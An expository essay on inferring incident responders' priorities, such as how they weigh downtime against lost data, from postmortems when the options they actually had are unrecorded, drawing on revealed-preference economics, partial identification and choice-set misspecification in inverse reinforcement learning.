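# Missing choice sets when inferring operator preferences from incident narratives

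## What a choice reveals, and what an incident report leaves out

An incident narrative is a written account of what happened in an incident and what its responders, the people working to resolve it, did. The usual form is the postmortem, which describes a failure in a computer system, including how it affected users and what the responders plan to change afterwards. Companies that run large online services write postmortems routinely. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping such services running), lists the usual triggers, including downtime past a set threshold, any data loss, and an on-call engineer having to undo a release or reroute traffic. Senior engineers review the draft, and the finished document joins a repository of past incidents.

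Maguire and Nash (2024), in *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines*, searched a public collection of more than 10,000 incident reports from nearly 600 organisations and found that the organisations seldom discuss how they traded one harm against another. Still, the reports describe many decisions made under pressure by people who knew the system. Could someone infer the operators' priorities from those decisions?

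The practical reason to try to infer operators' preferences from incident records is to automate incident response. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues (May 2026), describes software that pieces together what responders did from their chat messages, notes and typed commands. Google uses the resulting sequences to train and test AI agents that respond to alerts. When a responder marks an incident as mitigated, the software proposes a description of the fix, which the responder accepts or corrects. Agents are then tested against the accepted fixes, and an agent scores only if it picks the same action with the same parameters. One of these agents, AI Operator, already carries out fixes in minor incidents without waiting for human approval.

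An answer key of past fixes works well for outages that resemble past ones. In an unfamiliar outage, an agent has to know how the operators weigh one harm against another, and companies rarely write that down as a rate. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), on a day-long disruption of the code-hosting site, comes closer than most because the company states outright that it put data integrity ahead of usability and speed of recovery. But an agent can't determine from this ranking whether GitHub would keep the site down for a week to save ten seconds of comments. People therefore turn to reward inference, which uses a person's behaviour to estimate the reward function, or goals, they act on. Its best-known form is inverse reinforcement learning.

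Reward inference needs to know what the person turned down, and responders mostly write down what they did.

### From a choice to a preference

Economists call the underlying argument revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), X counts as at least as good as Y for a person who chose X from a set that also contained Y.

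Inferring a preference from a choice depends mostly on knowing which options were available. For shoppers, this is usually easy to establish. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) states the principle for a consumer who picks one bundle of goods when another was also affordable, and anyone who has the prices and the consumer's budget can work out what was affordable. Outages have no published equivalent of a price list that would let a reader work out which actions were open to the operator.

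Suppose a company's primary database fails. A second copy, the replica, runs five minutes behind it, so switching to the replica loses whatever users saved in the five minutes before the failure. The responders might do one of three things.

| Option | Minutes of downtime | Minutes of writes lost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: fail over to the replica | 10 | 5 | −10 − 5w |
| R: repair the primary in place | 90 | 0 | −90 |
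| O: run in read-only mode during the repair | 30 | 0 | −30 |

In read-only mode, users can look things up but can't save anything. The repair takes just as long, but the whole period counts as 30 minutes of downtime in this example because partial service is worth something. Utility is minus the downtime, minus w times the minutes of writes lost, where the data-loss weight w is the number of minutes of downtime the operator would accept to save one minute of writes. An analyst wants to know w, but the only relevant text in the postmortem is "we failed over".

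Suppose F and R were the only options. Choosing F then implies that −10 − 5w ≥ −90, so w ≤ 16. The operator would be indifferent at w = 16, so if we ignore ties, w < 16. A team that cared more about its data than this would have chosen the repair.

If read-only mode is also available, F is the best choice only under a stricter condition. Its value, −10 − 5w, must exceed −30, so w must be below 4. The repair option no longer affects the bound, since any option that beats O also beats R.

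If the responders could do nothing except fail over, their choice gives us no inequality to constrain w, which could be zero or a thousand. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a choice reveals nothing about a person's preferences when only one option is available.

An operator with a w of 3 would accept up to 15 minutes of downtime to save those five minutes of writes, while one with a w of 15 would accept up to 75. Both would fail over rather than wait for a 90-minute repair, but they would choose differently if read-only mode were also available.

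Each of these bounds is also an upper limit on w, so no number of failovers with these figures would show that the operator cares about data at all. A lower limit has to come from choices against failover. Picking R from {F, R} puts w above 16, and picking O from all three puts it above 4. No value of w explains picking R from all three, because read-only mode loses no more data and causes less downtime. An analyst who sees that choice has probably learned that read-only mode wasn't really available. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) urge economists to study models like this, in which an observed choice supports a conclusion other than that the person preferred what they chose.

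The figures in the table rest on an unstated assumption about how long the responders expected the repair to take. The encyclopedia entry credits Hausman with the argument that complicated choices depend on what people think will result as well as on what they want. Failing over instead of waiting for the repair puts w below 6 if this team expected the repair to take 40 minutes, and below 46 if it expected four hours. The actual repair time doesn't affect the bound, because responders have to choose based on an estimate. On the morning after the failure, GitHub's engineers told users to expect recovery in two hours, but the database copies were not back in sync until more than nine hours later. An analyst who put the actual duration into the formula would get a weight that nobody at GitHub had acted on.

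Operators must also judge how bad read-only mode is. Microsoft's *Postmortem* (2018), on an outage of more than 21 hours in its software-development service VSTS, is about the closest real report to the running example. The team chose to wait for the data centre to recover rather than use a read-only copy of the stored data or switch to restored backups and lose whatever the backups had missed. Buck Hodges, the director who signed the report, explains that read-only storage would have left the main services unusable, since developers could neither check in code nor save the output of builds. An operator who agrees would count read-only mode as close to 90 minutes of downtime in the example, which raises the ceiling on w back to 16.

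An archive holds many incidents, so an analyst can also check choices against one another. Economists use a consistency rule called the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who chose X when Y was available should not choose Y and reject X from any set containing both. Suppose the same company has a second outage with the same figures, and this time the postmortem reads "we repaired in place". An analyst who assumes the choice set was {F, R} both times infers a w below 16 from the first outage and above 16 from the second. Perhaps the company changed its mind, or a different engineer was on call. Or perhaps failover was impossible the second time, in which case the two choices are consistent.

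Agreement between incidents can mislead just as easily, by making a priority look settled when it may not be. GitHub (2021) again reported putting data integrity ahead of availability, this time by taking broken database copies out of service until they had finished processing a table rename. But those copies kept crashing under load whenever they recovered, so leaving them in service might have preserved very little availability, and a team that cared only moderately about data could have made the same choice.

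### What "available" can mean

A decision point is a moment in an incident when more than one action was possible. The feasible set contains everything technically possible at that point, which is the widest reading of "available". The choice set is smaller and contains only the options someone actually chose from, after limits of permission, knowledge and attention. Barseghyan and colleagues make the same distinction. They describe two reasons why an outsider may lack the choice set, and both apply to outages. The set may have been recordable but never recorded, as when a researcher can't tell which colleges admitted a student. Or it may have existed only in the chooser's head, like the computers a shopper was aware of.

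Permission is the easiest limit to see. Suppose the runbook, the written procedure for on-call staff, forbids failover whenever the replica is more than a minute behind, so the responders pick read-only mode. They knew how to fail over and the machinery worked, but they were choosing from {R, O}, and R beats O whatever w is, so their choice carries no information about w. The rule does carry some information about how its author viewed data loss. In the VSTS outage, the storage accounts could have failed over to another region, but that decision belonged to a separate team, Azure Storage. The VSTS team's waiting therefore doesn't show how it ranked waiting against a storage failover. Hodges adds that his team would have waited even if Azure Storage had failed over, had that meant losing data. His statement is useful, but it describes a choice the team didn't face.

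People do break rules, so a prohibition acts more like a penalty on an option than its removal from the choice set. A responder might defy the runbook and fail over even though read-only mode is available, while dreading the reprimand as much as ten extra minutes of downtime. Failing over is then worth −20 − 5w to them and read-only mode −30, so their choice implies that w is below 2. An analyst who left out the rule would still put the upper bound at 4.

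To an outside observer, lacking the credentials to do something looks like being forbidden to do it. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, on an outage of December 2024, shows how a team can know what to do and be unable to do it. Engineers found within minutes that a new monitoring service was overloading the control plane, the part of the system through which they administered their machines. The fix was to remove the service, but that required the control plane. The hours that followed are therefore not evidence that OpenAI was reluctant to remove the service. The engineers instead tried to regain access by shrinking the clusters, blocking traffic to the administrative interface and adding servers to it. Revealed preference requires options that exclude one another, and they did all three at once, so their behaviour doesn't show which of these they preferred either.

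A lockout often only delays an option. In the running example, if the colleague who has the failover password takes 20 minutes to reach, F is still available, but with 30 minutes of downtime and the same five minutes of lost writes. A team that repairs in place instead of waiting for the password then shows a w above 12, whereas the original figures would have implied a w above 16. A team that picks read-only mode shows only that it puts some value on its data.

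The choice set also depends on what the responders know. Read-only mode might be a switch that another team built last year. If nobody working on the incident has heard of it, they chose failover from {F, R}, and the ceiling is 16 even though the switch would have worked. This is a chronic problem at large companies; GitHub remarks that passing on the history of old trade-offs to newer staff gets harder as the company grows. Knowledge can also change during an incident. GitHub's engineers began with slow restores from remote backups, and by early the next morning they had worked out how to restore directly from their other data centre, so that option doesn't belong in a list of those they had at midnight.

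Responders don't always think of the options they know about. Even the engineer who built the read-only switch may not think of it while alerts are going off. A considered option is one that at least one responder weighed at the time, whether or not anyone wrote it down. A considered option isn't always in the choice set, since a responder may weigh failing over, then open the runbook and find that the rules forbid it.

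Operators' values can also affect which options they consider. GitHub's failover software had moved the databases to the West Coast, where they took in new writes for nearly 40 minutes. Going back to the East Coast copies would have put those writes at risk. The company wrote that this data "prevented us from considering options other than failing-forward", that is, carrying on from the West Coast. The team excluded the other options from its choice set because they endangered the data. An analyst who files the case under "no alternatives" loses the best evidence in the document, because a choice set with one option reveals no preference by itself. Barseghyan and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting choice sets depend on preferences in any way.

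Chat logs also don't reliably show which options people considered. Suppose the incident commander, who makes the decision, thinks of read-only mode but dismisses it without typing anything. The log shows only a discussion of F and R. The true ceiling on the commander's w is 4, but an analyst working from the log gets 16, which is correct but loose. Now suppose that only a junior engineer thought of read-only mode and kept quiet. It is still a considered option by the definition above, and the engineer may well mention it in an interview afterwards. But the commander never thought of it, so including it in the commander's choice set gives a ceiling of 4 that may be false. A log can also include options that nobody weighed, such as when somebody jokes, "or we could unplug it and go home".

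Even options that the responders did voice may not reach the postmortem. A chapter in Google's second book on the subject, also called *Postmortem Culture*, praises a report whose writers condensed the chat transcripts and linked to the full versions. This helps readers, but it leaves the deliberation in the linked transcripts rather than in the narrative. Google's *Example Postmortem*, about an invented outage of a Shakespeare search engine, has headings for impact, causes, resolution, lessons and timeline, but none for options the team turned down. Google holds its AI agents to a stricter standard. In *AI in SRE*, the article accompanying the white paper of the same name, Malesevic and Heiser require agents to be able to explain which options they considered and rejected.

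The last options to consider are hindsight options, which people name only in the review after an incident. In the Shakespeare example, one follow-up task is to add load shedding, which means turning away some requests so that the servers can cope with the rest. The search engine had no such feature during the outage. OpenAI's engineers likewise promised emergency "break-glass" access to the control plane, which they had lacked during their incident. Neither option belongs in a choice set, because no responder weighed it at the time.

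An option that first appears in the review isn't necessarily a hindsight option, however. "We should have gone read-only" might be a new idea, or the commander might have considered it for five minutes during the incident without typing it. The sentence looks the same either way, but the ceiling on w is 16 if the idea is new and 4 if the commander considered it.

Adding an option the team didn't have does more damage to this kind of bound on w than leaving out one it rejected. Suppose the true w is 10 and the team can choose only from {F, R}. Failing over scores −60 and repairing scores −90, so the team fails over. An analyst who adds read-only mode because the review mentions it wrongly concludes that w is below 4. With a w of 10, the team would have chosen read-only mode, at −30, if it had been in the set. Leaving out an option the team really rejected makes the bound wider, but the bound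 stays true.

### Which set each question needs

To estimate w, an analyst needs the decision-maker's choice set and the consequences that person expected. A list of the options that were technically possible, or of those someone mentioned, is not an adequate substitute for the choice set. Voiced options matter more when several people decide together, because a group can't reject an option that only one member has thought of.

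A company's priorities can differ from those of the engineer on call. The evidence about the company's priorities is in which actions were feasible but not permitted, and what would have been lost by taking them. Customers' priorities can differ too. Some Microsoft customers told Hodges that they would accept data loss to get a large team working again, and others that they would wait however long it took, so whichever w the operator acts on is wrong for some of them. He proposed looking into letting customers choose for themselves.

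A reviewer who wants to know whether the outage could have ended sooner has a different task, and should use hindsight to consider the whole feasible set, including options nobody thought of. Load shedding and break-glass access are proposals for enlarging the feasible set next time. Predicting what the same team will do in its next outage requires knowing w, what the team will be allowed to do, and which options its members are likely to think of.

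An automated agent may have different options from the people it learns from. It may have credentials that the night shift lacked, or face restrictions that people don't. The team with a w of 10 failed over because nobody had heard of read-only mode. If an agent that can use read-only mode copies the recorded fix, it scores −60 by the team's own values, when read-only mode would have scored −30. An agent that works from the team's priorities can do better, but only once it knows that w is above 4, and it can't learn that from the postmortem. Even a reader who knows for certain that the team chose from {F, R} learns only that w is below 16. Within that range, failover is the right choice if w is below 4, and read-only mode is right if w is above 4.

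## What economics can infer when the options are unobserved

Economists often know what people chose without knowing which options they had, so their results help show how much a list of actions alone can reveal about w.

If people may have had only one option, any behaviour fits any preference. Suppose a company has had ten outages with the figures of the running example, and its teams failed over in seven and repaired in place in three. An analyst can pick any w, whether zero or 1,000, and fit this record perfectly by supposing that failover was the only option in the first seven outages and repair the only option in the other three. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) prove the general result in *Revealed Attentional Interference* by setting the probability of each one-option set equal to the frequency with which people chose that option. The proof works for any number of observed choices, so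 data from more outages would not narrow the range of possible w.

Economists would call w unidentified here, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not settle its value. A quantity is partially identified when the data narrow it to a range but not to one value. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes how researchers handle partial identification. They start with what they can infer from the data alone, then add assumptions one at a time and report how much each one narrows the range. Molinari also quotes a 1950 warning by Koopmans and Reiersøl against choosing assumptions because they make an answer possible. That temptation is strong with incident records, since the actions alone don't narrow the possible values of w.

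The opposite explanation, that the teams considered everything, is hard to rule out too. In *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) take a population of buyers who each overlook some products and construct a second population who overlook nothing but rank those same products below all the others. Both populations buy the same things at every price, as long as price changes don't affect what people consider. By the same reasoning, a team that never thinks of read-only mode makes the same choices as a team that considers it but ranks it last.

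In the running example, the utility formula rules out a strong dislike of read-only mode, so a repair in place shows that read-only mode was missing from the choice set. This inference fails if an analyst doubts the formula, perhaps because the team once had trouble getting a database out of read-only mode.

Bhattacharya and Martin also show how an extreme case can separate the two explanations. If a subsidy makes a product so attractive that everyone who considers it buys it, the share of people who buy it equals the share who consider it. The equivalent case in an outage is a fully up-to-date replica. Failing over then causes ten minutes of downtime but loses no data, which is better than the other options at every w. If teams fail over in six out of ten such outages, failover was in the choice set in about 60% of them. To apply that figure to other outages, an analyst has to assume that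 responders think of failover equally often when the replica is behind. This is doubtful, because seeing no lag on a monitoring screen is likely to make responders think of failover.

Some questions can be answered without separating attention from preference. Bhattacharya and Martin's main result is that economists can work out how much money would compensate consumers for a price change without knowing which options each consumer considered, provided those options stay the same. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict how often the same teams will fail over at different replica lags could use past frequencies, given enough data. Those frequencies won't help predict what an automated agent will do if it has options the teams never considered.

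How an analyst can deal with a missing choice set depends on why it is missing. Some limits on the options are recorded outside the postmortem. Barseghyan and colleagues cite a study of vending machines by Conlon and Mortimer, who used periodic stock counts to establish what was on sale. For an outage, an analyst might check the on-call engineer's permissions, the runbook then in force, and the monitoring data on the replica's lag. There is no such record of which options the engineer thought of, so researchers have to ask people or make assumptions, and economists have mostly made assumptions.

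### Assuming a minimum number of options

Barseghyan and colleagues try to assume as little as possible. They start from the random utility model, in which each person picks the option with the highest utility. Utility depends partly on things the researcher can't see, so the researcher treats that part as a random draw and tries to learn its distribution. In the running example, the unseen part is w, which varies from team to team.

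The standard version of the model, developed by Daniel McFadden, requires the researcher to know everyone's choice set. Barseghyan and colleagues require only that every choice set contain at least κ (kappa) options, where κ is a known number greater than one. They still need to know the feasible set, but they don't assume anything about which feasible options a given person considered.

Knowing the minimum size of a choice set is enough to rule out some choices. Suppose there are |D| feasible options and each choice set contains at least κ of them. Someone who chose X liked it more than at least κ − 1 other options, so X is among their best |D| − κ + 1. With five feasible options and a κ of 3, for instance, people must have chosen one of their top three. Even the third-best is possible, because they would choose it if their choice set held only that option and the two worse ones.

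The running example has three feasible options, which gives the following bounds.

| The team chose | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: fail over | no bound | w below 16 | w below 4 |
| O: read-only mode | no bound | no bound | w above 4 |
| R: repair in place | no bound | w above 16 | no w fits |

When κ is 2, a team that failed over rejected at least one alternative, but the analyst doesn't know which one and can rely only on the looser bound of 16. When κ is 3, the team rejected both, and the bound tightens to 4.

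When κ is 2, a team's choice of read-only mode doesn't narrow the range of w, because the team may have rejected only the repair, which is worse than read-only mode at every w. A team that repaired in place can't have rejected read-only mode, so it must have rejected failover, which puts w above 16. The team also can't have had all three options, so an analyst who assumed a κ of 3 would have to give up either that assumption or the utility formula.

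The bounds depend heavily on how many feasible options the analyst lists. Suppose the team could also have restored last night's backup, with four hours of downtime and ten hours of lost writes. Failing over is better on both counts, but adding the backup brings the number of feasible options to four. With a κ of 2, the team may have rejected only the backup, so its choice to fail over no longer limits w. A κ of 3 restores the ceiling of 16, and a κ of 4 lowers it to 4. Barseghyan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 101 feasible options, where the range of possible preferences shrank substantially as κ rose from 10 to 90.

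An insurer's list of products has a definite length, but a list of responders' options doesn't, because they can nearly always think of another bad one. An analyst could leave out the bad options, but then κ must count only the serious ones. If a team thought of failing over and of restoring the backup, but only one of these was a serious option, setting κ to 2 for the shorter list could produce a false bound.

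The same reasoning applies to frequencies. Suppose teams at many companies face the outage in the example, and 70% fail over, 20% use read-only mode and 10% repair in place. If κ is 2, everyone who failed over has a w below 16 and everyone who repaired has a w above 16. The teams that used read-only mode could be on either side, so the share of teams with a w below 16 is between 70% and 90%. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that, under the given assumptions, a distribution of preferences could have produced the observed choices if and only if it satisfies all the inequalities of this kind.

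They also show how to relax the minimum size a little. Suppose each team has up to a 20% chance of having just one option, a limit the analyst would still have to justify. Some of the failovers could then have come from teams with a w above 16 that had no alternative, so the range widens to between 62.5% and 100%.

### How limited options change estimates of risk aversion

Barseghyan and colleagues tried their method on 111,890 households that first bought car insurance from a large American company between 1998 and 2007. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a collision claim that the customer pays, from $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000, and lower deductibles had higher premiums. The researchers knew the prices each household faced and estimated its chance of making a claim. They didn't know which deductibles the sales agent had quoted or the household had considered. They assumed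 that every household chose from at least three, the highest minimum consistent with the data.

The $200 deductible gave the clearest sign of missing options. For every household, moving from $100 to $200 saved as much on the premium as moving from $200 to $250. A household willing to accept another $100 of exposure for that saving should be even more willing to accept another $50 for the same saving, so it should choose $250. Any other household should stay at $100. So $200 is almost never the best choice at any plausible level of risk aversion. Yet 15.2% of households chose it, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Under the model, those households' choice sets must have lacked whichever of the two neighbouring deductibles suited them better.

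The model can explain the observed choices only if at least 76% of households chose from fewer than five deductibles. This figure relies on the added assumption that the size of a household's choice set doesn't depend on its risk aversion. Only 16.7% of households made a choice that was wrong at every level of risk aversion the model allowed, but a household with a limited choice set often makes no visible mistake because its favourite may still be in the set. The researchers also found evidence of limited choice sets by comparing groups of households. Those facing higher prices and a lower risk of a claim should choose high deductibles more often, but in some comparisons they didn't.

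Allowing for missing options changed the estimates of what people wanted. Barseghyan and colleagues found that a household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307, on top of the expected loss of $100, to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Cohen and Einav, who had earlier studied Israeli drivers and assumed that everyone considered every deductible, obtained an estimate equivalent to $267, toward the top of that range. Barseghyan and colleagues' data were also consistent with at least a quarter of households hardly minding risk.

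The researchers then tried two more specific assumptions about how choice sets form. When they assumed that households draw their sets completely at random, the average came out between $115 and $117. When they let each deductible have its own probability of entering the set, it came out between $211 and $216. Both ranges are narrow, but they are almost $100 apart, so the precision came from the assumptions. The data were rich enough to reject the first assumption, but an incident archive would rarely allow such a test. An analyst who picked a convenient assumption about attention might therefore get a precise but wrong w with no warning.

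### When removing an option changes the choice

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) assumes that removing an option that someone is ignoring doesn't change which other options they consider. It calls a pattern of attention with this property an attention filter. For example, a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results will consider the same items if one disappears from the second page. The paper assumes nothing about how many options people consider.

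Under this assumption, some changes of choice reveal what people were considering. Suppose someone picks X when Y is available, then picks something other than X once Y is removed. If they had been ignoring Y, removing it would have left them considering the same options, and they would have picked X again. So they considered Y the first time, and since they chose X, they preferred X to Y.

Two outages could meet this condition. In March, all three options in the running example work, and the team fails over. In June, the figures are the same, but a bug has disabled read-only mode, and the team repairs in place although failover still works. Removing read-only mode changed the choice, so the team must have considered it in March and preferred to fail over. This means w is below 4, even if neither postmortem records a discussion of read-only mode.

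A team with w below 4 should have preferred failover in June as well. If the model is right, the team didn't think of it then. Perhaps the controls for failover and read-only mode are on the same page of the admin console, and nobody opened the page while read-only mode was broken.

The inference is weaker the more the two outages differ. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the rule may fail when people learn something from which options are available, and that could easily happen here. If the bug in read-only mode made the responders distrust the replica, they had a good reason to avoid failing over in June, whatever they had considered in March. A new on-call engineer or a recent scare over lost data could also explain the change.

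This method cannot infer the preferences of a team whose choices are consistent. A team that fails over whether or not read-only mode works may prefer failover, or it may never think of anything else. For such cases, Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest looking for other evidence of what people considered, such as eye tracking. If a researcher can establish that someone considered Y and chose X, that one choice is enough to infer a preference for X. A chat message proposing read-only mode could therefore replace the June outage as evidence, provided that the person who made the decision read it.

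### Repeated choices and changes in attention

With enough choices by the same person, researchers can sometimes estimate the choice set itself. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, do this with purchases of breakfast cereal. A shopper who keeps alternating between two brands probably considers only those two, while one who also buys a third must consider at least three. The overall frequency of each choice y is a weighted average across the possible choice sets:

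Pr(y) = Σ m(D) × F(y | D)

D is a possible choice set, m(D) is the share of shoppers who have that set, and F(y | D) is how often they choose y. The researchers want to recover both m and F.

Aguiar and Kashaev need at least three choices from each shopper. They assume that the shopper's choice set stays the same throughout and that the shopper sometimes chooses each option in it. They also assume that, for people with the same choice set and the same observed circumstances, one choice doesn't help predict the next. Finally, they need either few possible choice sets or a long series of choices, because the number of possible sets grows quickly, from seven with three options to 1,023 with ten. Their records were roughly weekly.

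Incident archives are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions, even at a company with frequent outages. On-call engineers rotate, so three similar outages may involve three different decision-makers. Responders tend to repeat what worked last time, which makes one choice a good predictor of the next. And companies write postmortems largely to change what happens in future. If a review leads to a new read-only switch or a stricter failover rule, the choice set has changed by the next outage.

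Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, uses a simpler rule that counts anything a person has chosen before as an option they considered this time. In Guevara's simulations, as few as five past choices per person seemed to be enough for good estimates. But the attributes of each option, and the person's probability of choosing it, have to stay the same from one choice to the next, and the method failed when the attributes varied. A commuter who makes the same trip every morning may come close to meeting this condition, but database failures don't, if only because how far the replica is behind varies between failures.

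Crawford, Griffith and Iaria also rely on sets of options that a person certainly considered, which they call sufficient sets. Their method uses logit, a standard version of the random utility model in which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, so a researcher can compare some of the options without the complete list. According to Barseghyan and colleagues' summary, the method also requires choice sets to be independent of preferences among people with the same observed characteristics. The sets can change over time only in restricted ways, and Aguiar and Kashaev describe the main cases as sets that stay the same and sets that grow.

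The set of options an engineer knows about plausibly grows over time. Suppose an engineer used read-only mode in March and failed over in September, when the figures matched the running example. The engineer knew about read-only mode by September, so if it was still available and permitted, and the engineer thought of it, then w is below 4. This bound applies only to that engineer, but it doesn't need logit or a large sample. However, an engineer may not remember a known option in the middle of the night, so the inference is more convincing if the outages were a week apart than if they were six months apart.

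Another approach uses exclusion restrictions, which here are assumptions that one factor affects what people consider but not what they want, and that another affects what they want but not what they consider. Barseghyan and colleagues give the example of Goeree's study of personal computers. Goeree assumed that advertising affects which computers shoppers know about but not how much they like them, and that a computer's features affect how much shoppers like it but not whether they know about it.

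Suppose a group of companies adds a read-only button to the screen that outage responders open first. Before the change, nobody thinks of read-only mode, and teams fail over 80% of the time and repair in place 20% of the time in outages with the example's figures. After the change, everyone considers all three options, and teams fail over half the time and use read-only mode half the time. If the button affected only attention, half of the teams have a w below 4 and 20% have a w above 16. The remaining 30% are in between, and no single choice with these figures could have placed a team in that middle group.

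Companies often add such a button after a bad outage, and the outage may also have changed how people feel about losing data. The time of day has a similar problem. Fewer colleagues are around at night to suggest alternatives, but downtime also does less harm because fewer users are affected. A training exercise on read-only mode is a better candidate if the company scheduled it long in advance. Even then, an analyst would need many comparable outages before and after the exercise.

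### What an archive of dissimilar incidents allows

Barseghyan and colleagues had a single list of five deductibles, known prices and more than 100,000 households. The public collection that Maguire and Nash searched averages about 17 reports per organisation, covering different systems and kinds of failure. Pooling reports across organisations would produce a larger sample, but a bank and a photo-sharing site probably don't put the same value on a minute of writes.

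Counting how often teams choose each option would be an unreliable way to infer their preferences, even in a large archive. Suppose teams fail over in 60% of outages and use read-only mode in 40%. If they always think of failover but think of read-only mode only half the time, they choose read-only mode in 80% of the cases where they consider it. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, works out when we can still infer from choice frequencies which option people rank higher. With limited attention, a ranking rule that works whatever form people's unobserved tastes take requires a particular balance among the probabilities of considering different sets of options. The conditions become more restrictive as the number of options grows. Without that balance, opposite rankings can produce the same frequencies. Recording every team's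 options wouldn't fully solve the problem. Wang (2026) proves in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* that any pattern of choices can come from rational people if their options depend on their preferences.

Differences between incidents are less of a problem for the simple bounds on w, and can even narrow them. Suppose the same team has another outage, in a system with no read-only mode. Failing over would take 10 minutes and lose 20 minutes of writes, while the repair would take 70 minutes. Failing over is worth −10 − 20w and repairing is worth −70, so the team would be indifferent at a w of 3. If it considers both options and chooses the repair, its w is above 3. Combined with the ceiling of 16 from the original outage, this puts w between 3 and 16. Two outages with identical figures couldn't have produced that range, because they would have the same point of indifference.

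This calculation assumes that w stayed the same and that the analyst knows what outcome the responders expected from each option. Errors in those expectations greatly affect what the analyst can infer. Barseghyan and colleagues tested their results by adding random noise to how households valued each deductible. A small amount of noise barely changed the range for average risk aversion. When the typical size of the noise reached half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data could no longer rule out that every household was indifferent to risk. Responders' estimates of repair times can easily be off by more than that, as GitHub's forecast was.

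The calculation also needs a κ of 2 in both outages. Whether that is reasonable depends on the report. Experienced responders often weigh only one option, so an analyst shouldn't assume a second by default. But some reports mention an option the team rejected. Microsoft's report, for example, includes the reason the team didn't use a read-only copy of the data. If such a statement is true and the person in charge weighed the option, an analyst doesn't need to assume a minimum choice set size for that outage.

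## What goes wrong when reward inference assumes the wrong options

The bounds on w so far assume that a team always picks its best option. Reward inference in machine learning usually relaxes this assumption, because people make mistakes. A learner, a program that infers rewards from behaviour, starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates those probabilities after every choice it observes.

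Reward inference can work on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. A road map shows which routes were available on those trips, but a learner working from incident narratives has to assume which options the operator had.

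### How the assumed options enter the calculation

The usual model of a fallible person is the Boltzmann formula, which gives the probability of choosing option c from a choice set C:

P(c | C) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in C. U is utility, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks better options over worse ones. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the best option.

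Economists call the same formula logit. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard economic model of repeated choices and a widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning predict identical behaviour. Economists attribute the apparent randomness to tastes that the researcher can't see, while the machine-learning version assumes people get a bonus for varying their actions. Nobody could distinguish the two from records of behaviour, so what economists have learned about missing options in logit models also applies to reward inference.

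In the running example, let β be 0.1 per minute, which makes people about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option worth ten minutes more. With a w of 10, failing over is worth −60, the repair −90 and read-only mode −30. A team that can only fail over or repair then fails over with a probability of about 0.95. If it can also use read-only mode, that probability falls to about 0.05, because read-only mode adds a large term to the denominator while the value of failing over stays at −60.

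A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer w from the team's choice. Suppose it thinks that a w of 2 and a w of 10 are equally likely, and then reads "we failed over" in a postmortem. If it assumes the options were {F, R}, its probability for a w of 2 rises only from 50% to 51%, because a team with either w would almost certainly have failed over. Adding the third option, which the postmortem doesn't mention, raises that probability to 94%.

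Assuming an extra option can also make the learner less sure of w. If the postmortem reads "we repaired in place", a learner that assumes {F, R} calculates that this choice is about 19 times as likely with a w of 20 as with a w of 10. Adding read-only mode cuts the ratio to about 1.05, because the repair is then a mistake at any w and the formula gives teams with either w about the same small chance of making it.

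### Five ways to get the choice set wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) introduced the idea that a learner may be wrong about the choice set. Its example is a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and doesn't notice a cheaper pack that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

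The researchers sort such errors by how the assumed set differs from the actual one and where the best option lies. The assumed set can leave out real options (1), add unavailable ones (2), or do both (3). The best option in the two sets combined can be in both of them (A) or only in the assumed set (B). B1 is impossible because an assumed set that only leaves options out has nothing the actual set lacks. That leaves A1, A2, A3, B2 and B3. The researchers ignored cases in which the person chose something outside the assumed set, since the robot would then detect that the set was wrong.

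The simulation comparing the five classes uses four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Each square holds an amount of lava from 0 to 1, and the bottom-right square is the goal. The robot starts in the top-left corner and has 35 steps. The true reward depends on whether the robot reaches the goal, how much lava it crosses and how long it takes. The robot is given the value of the goal but has to infer how the person values lava and time.

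For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of actual and assumed choice sets per grid, or 24 in all. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in the actual set. The robot inferred the reward from this route, once with the actual set and once with the assumed set, and planned a route each time. Regret is how much worse the route based on the assumed set was than the route based on the actual set, judged by the person's true reward. It is negative if the wrong set happened to produce a better route.

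| Class | Error in the assumed set | Where the best option is | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | leaves out real options | both sets | 0.04 |
| A2 | adds unavailable options | both sets | −0.04 |
| A3 | does both | both sets | −0.001 |
| B2 | adds unavailable options | assumed set only | 0.228 |
| B3 | does both | assumed set only | 2.059 |

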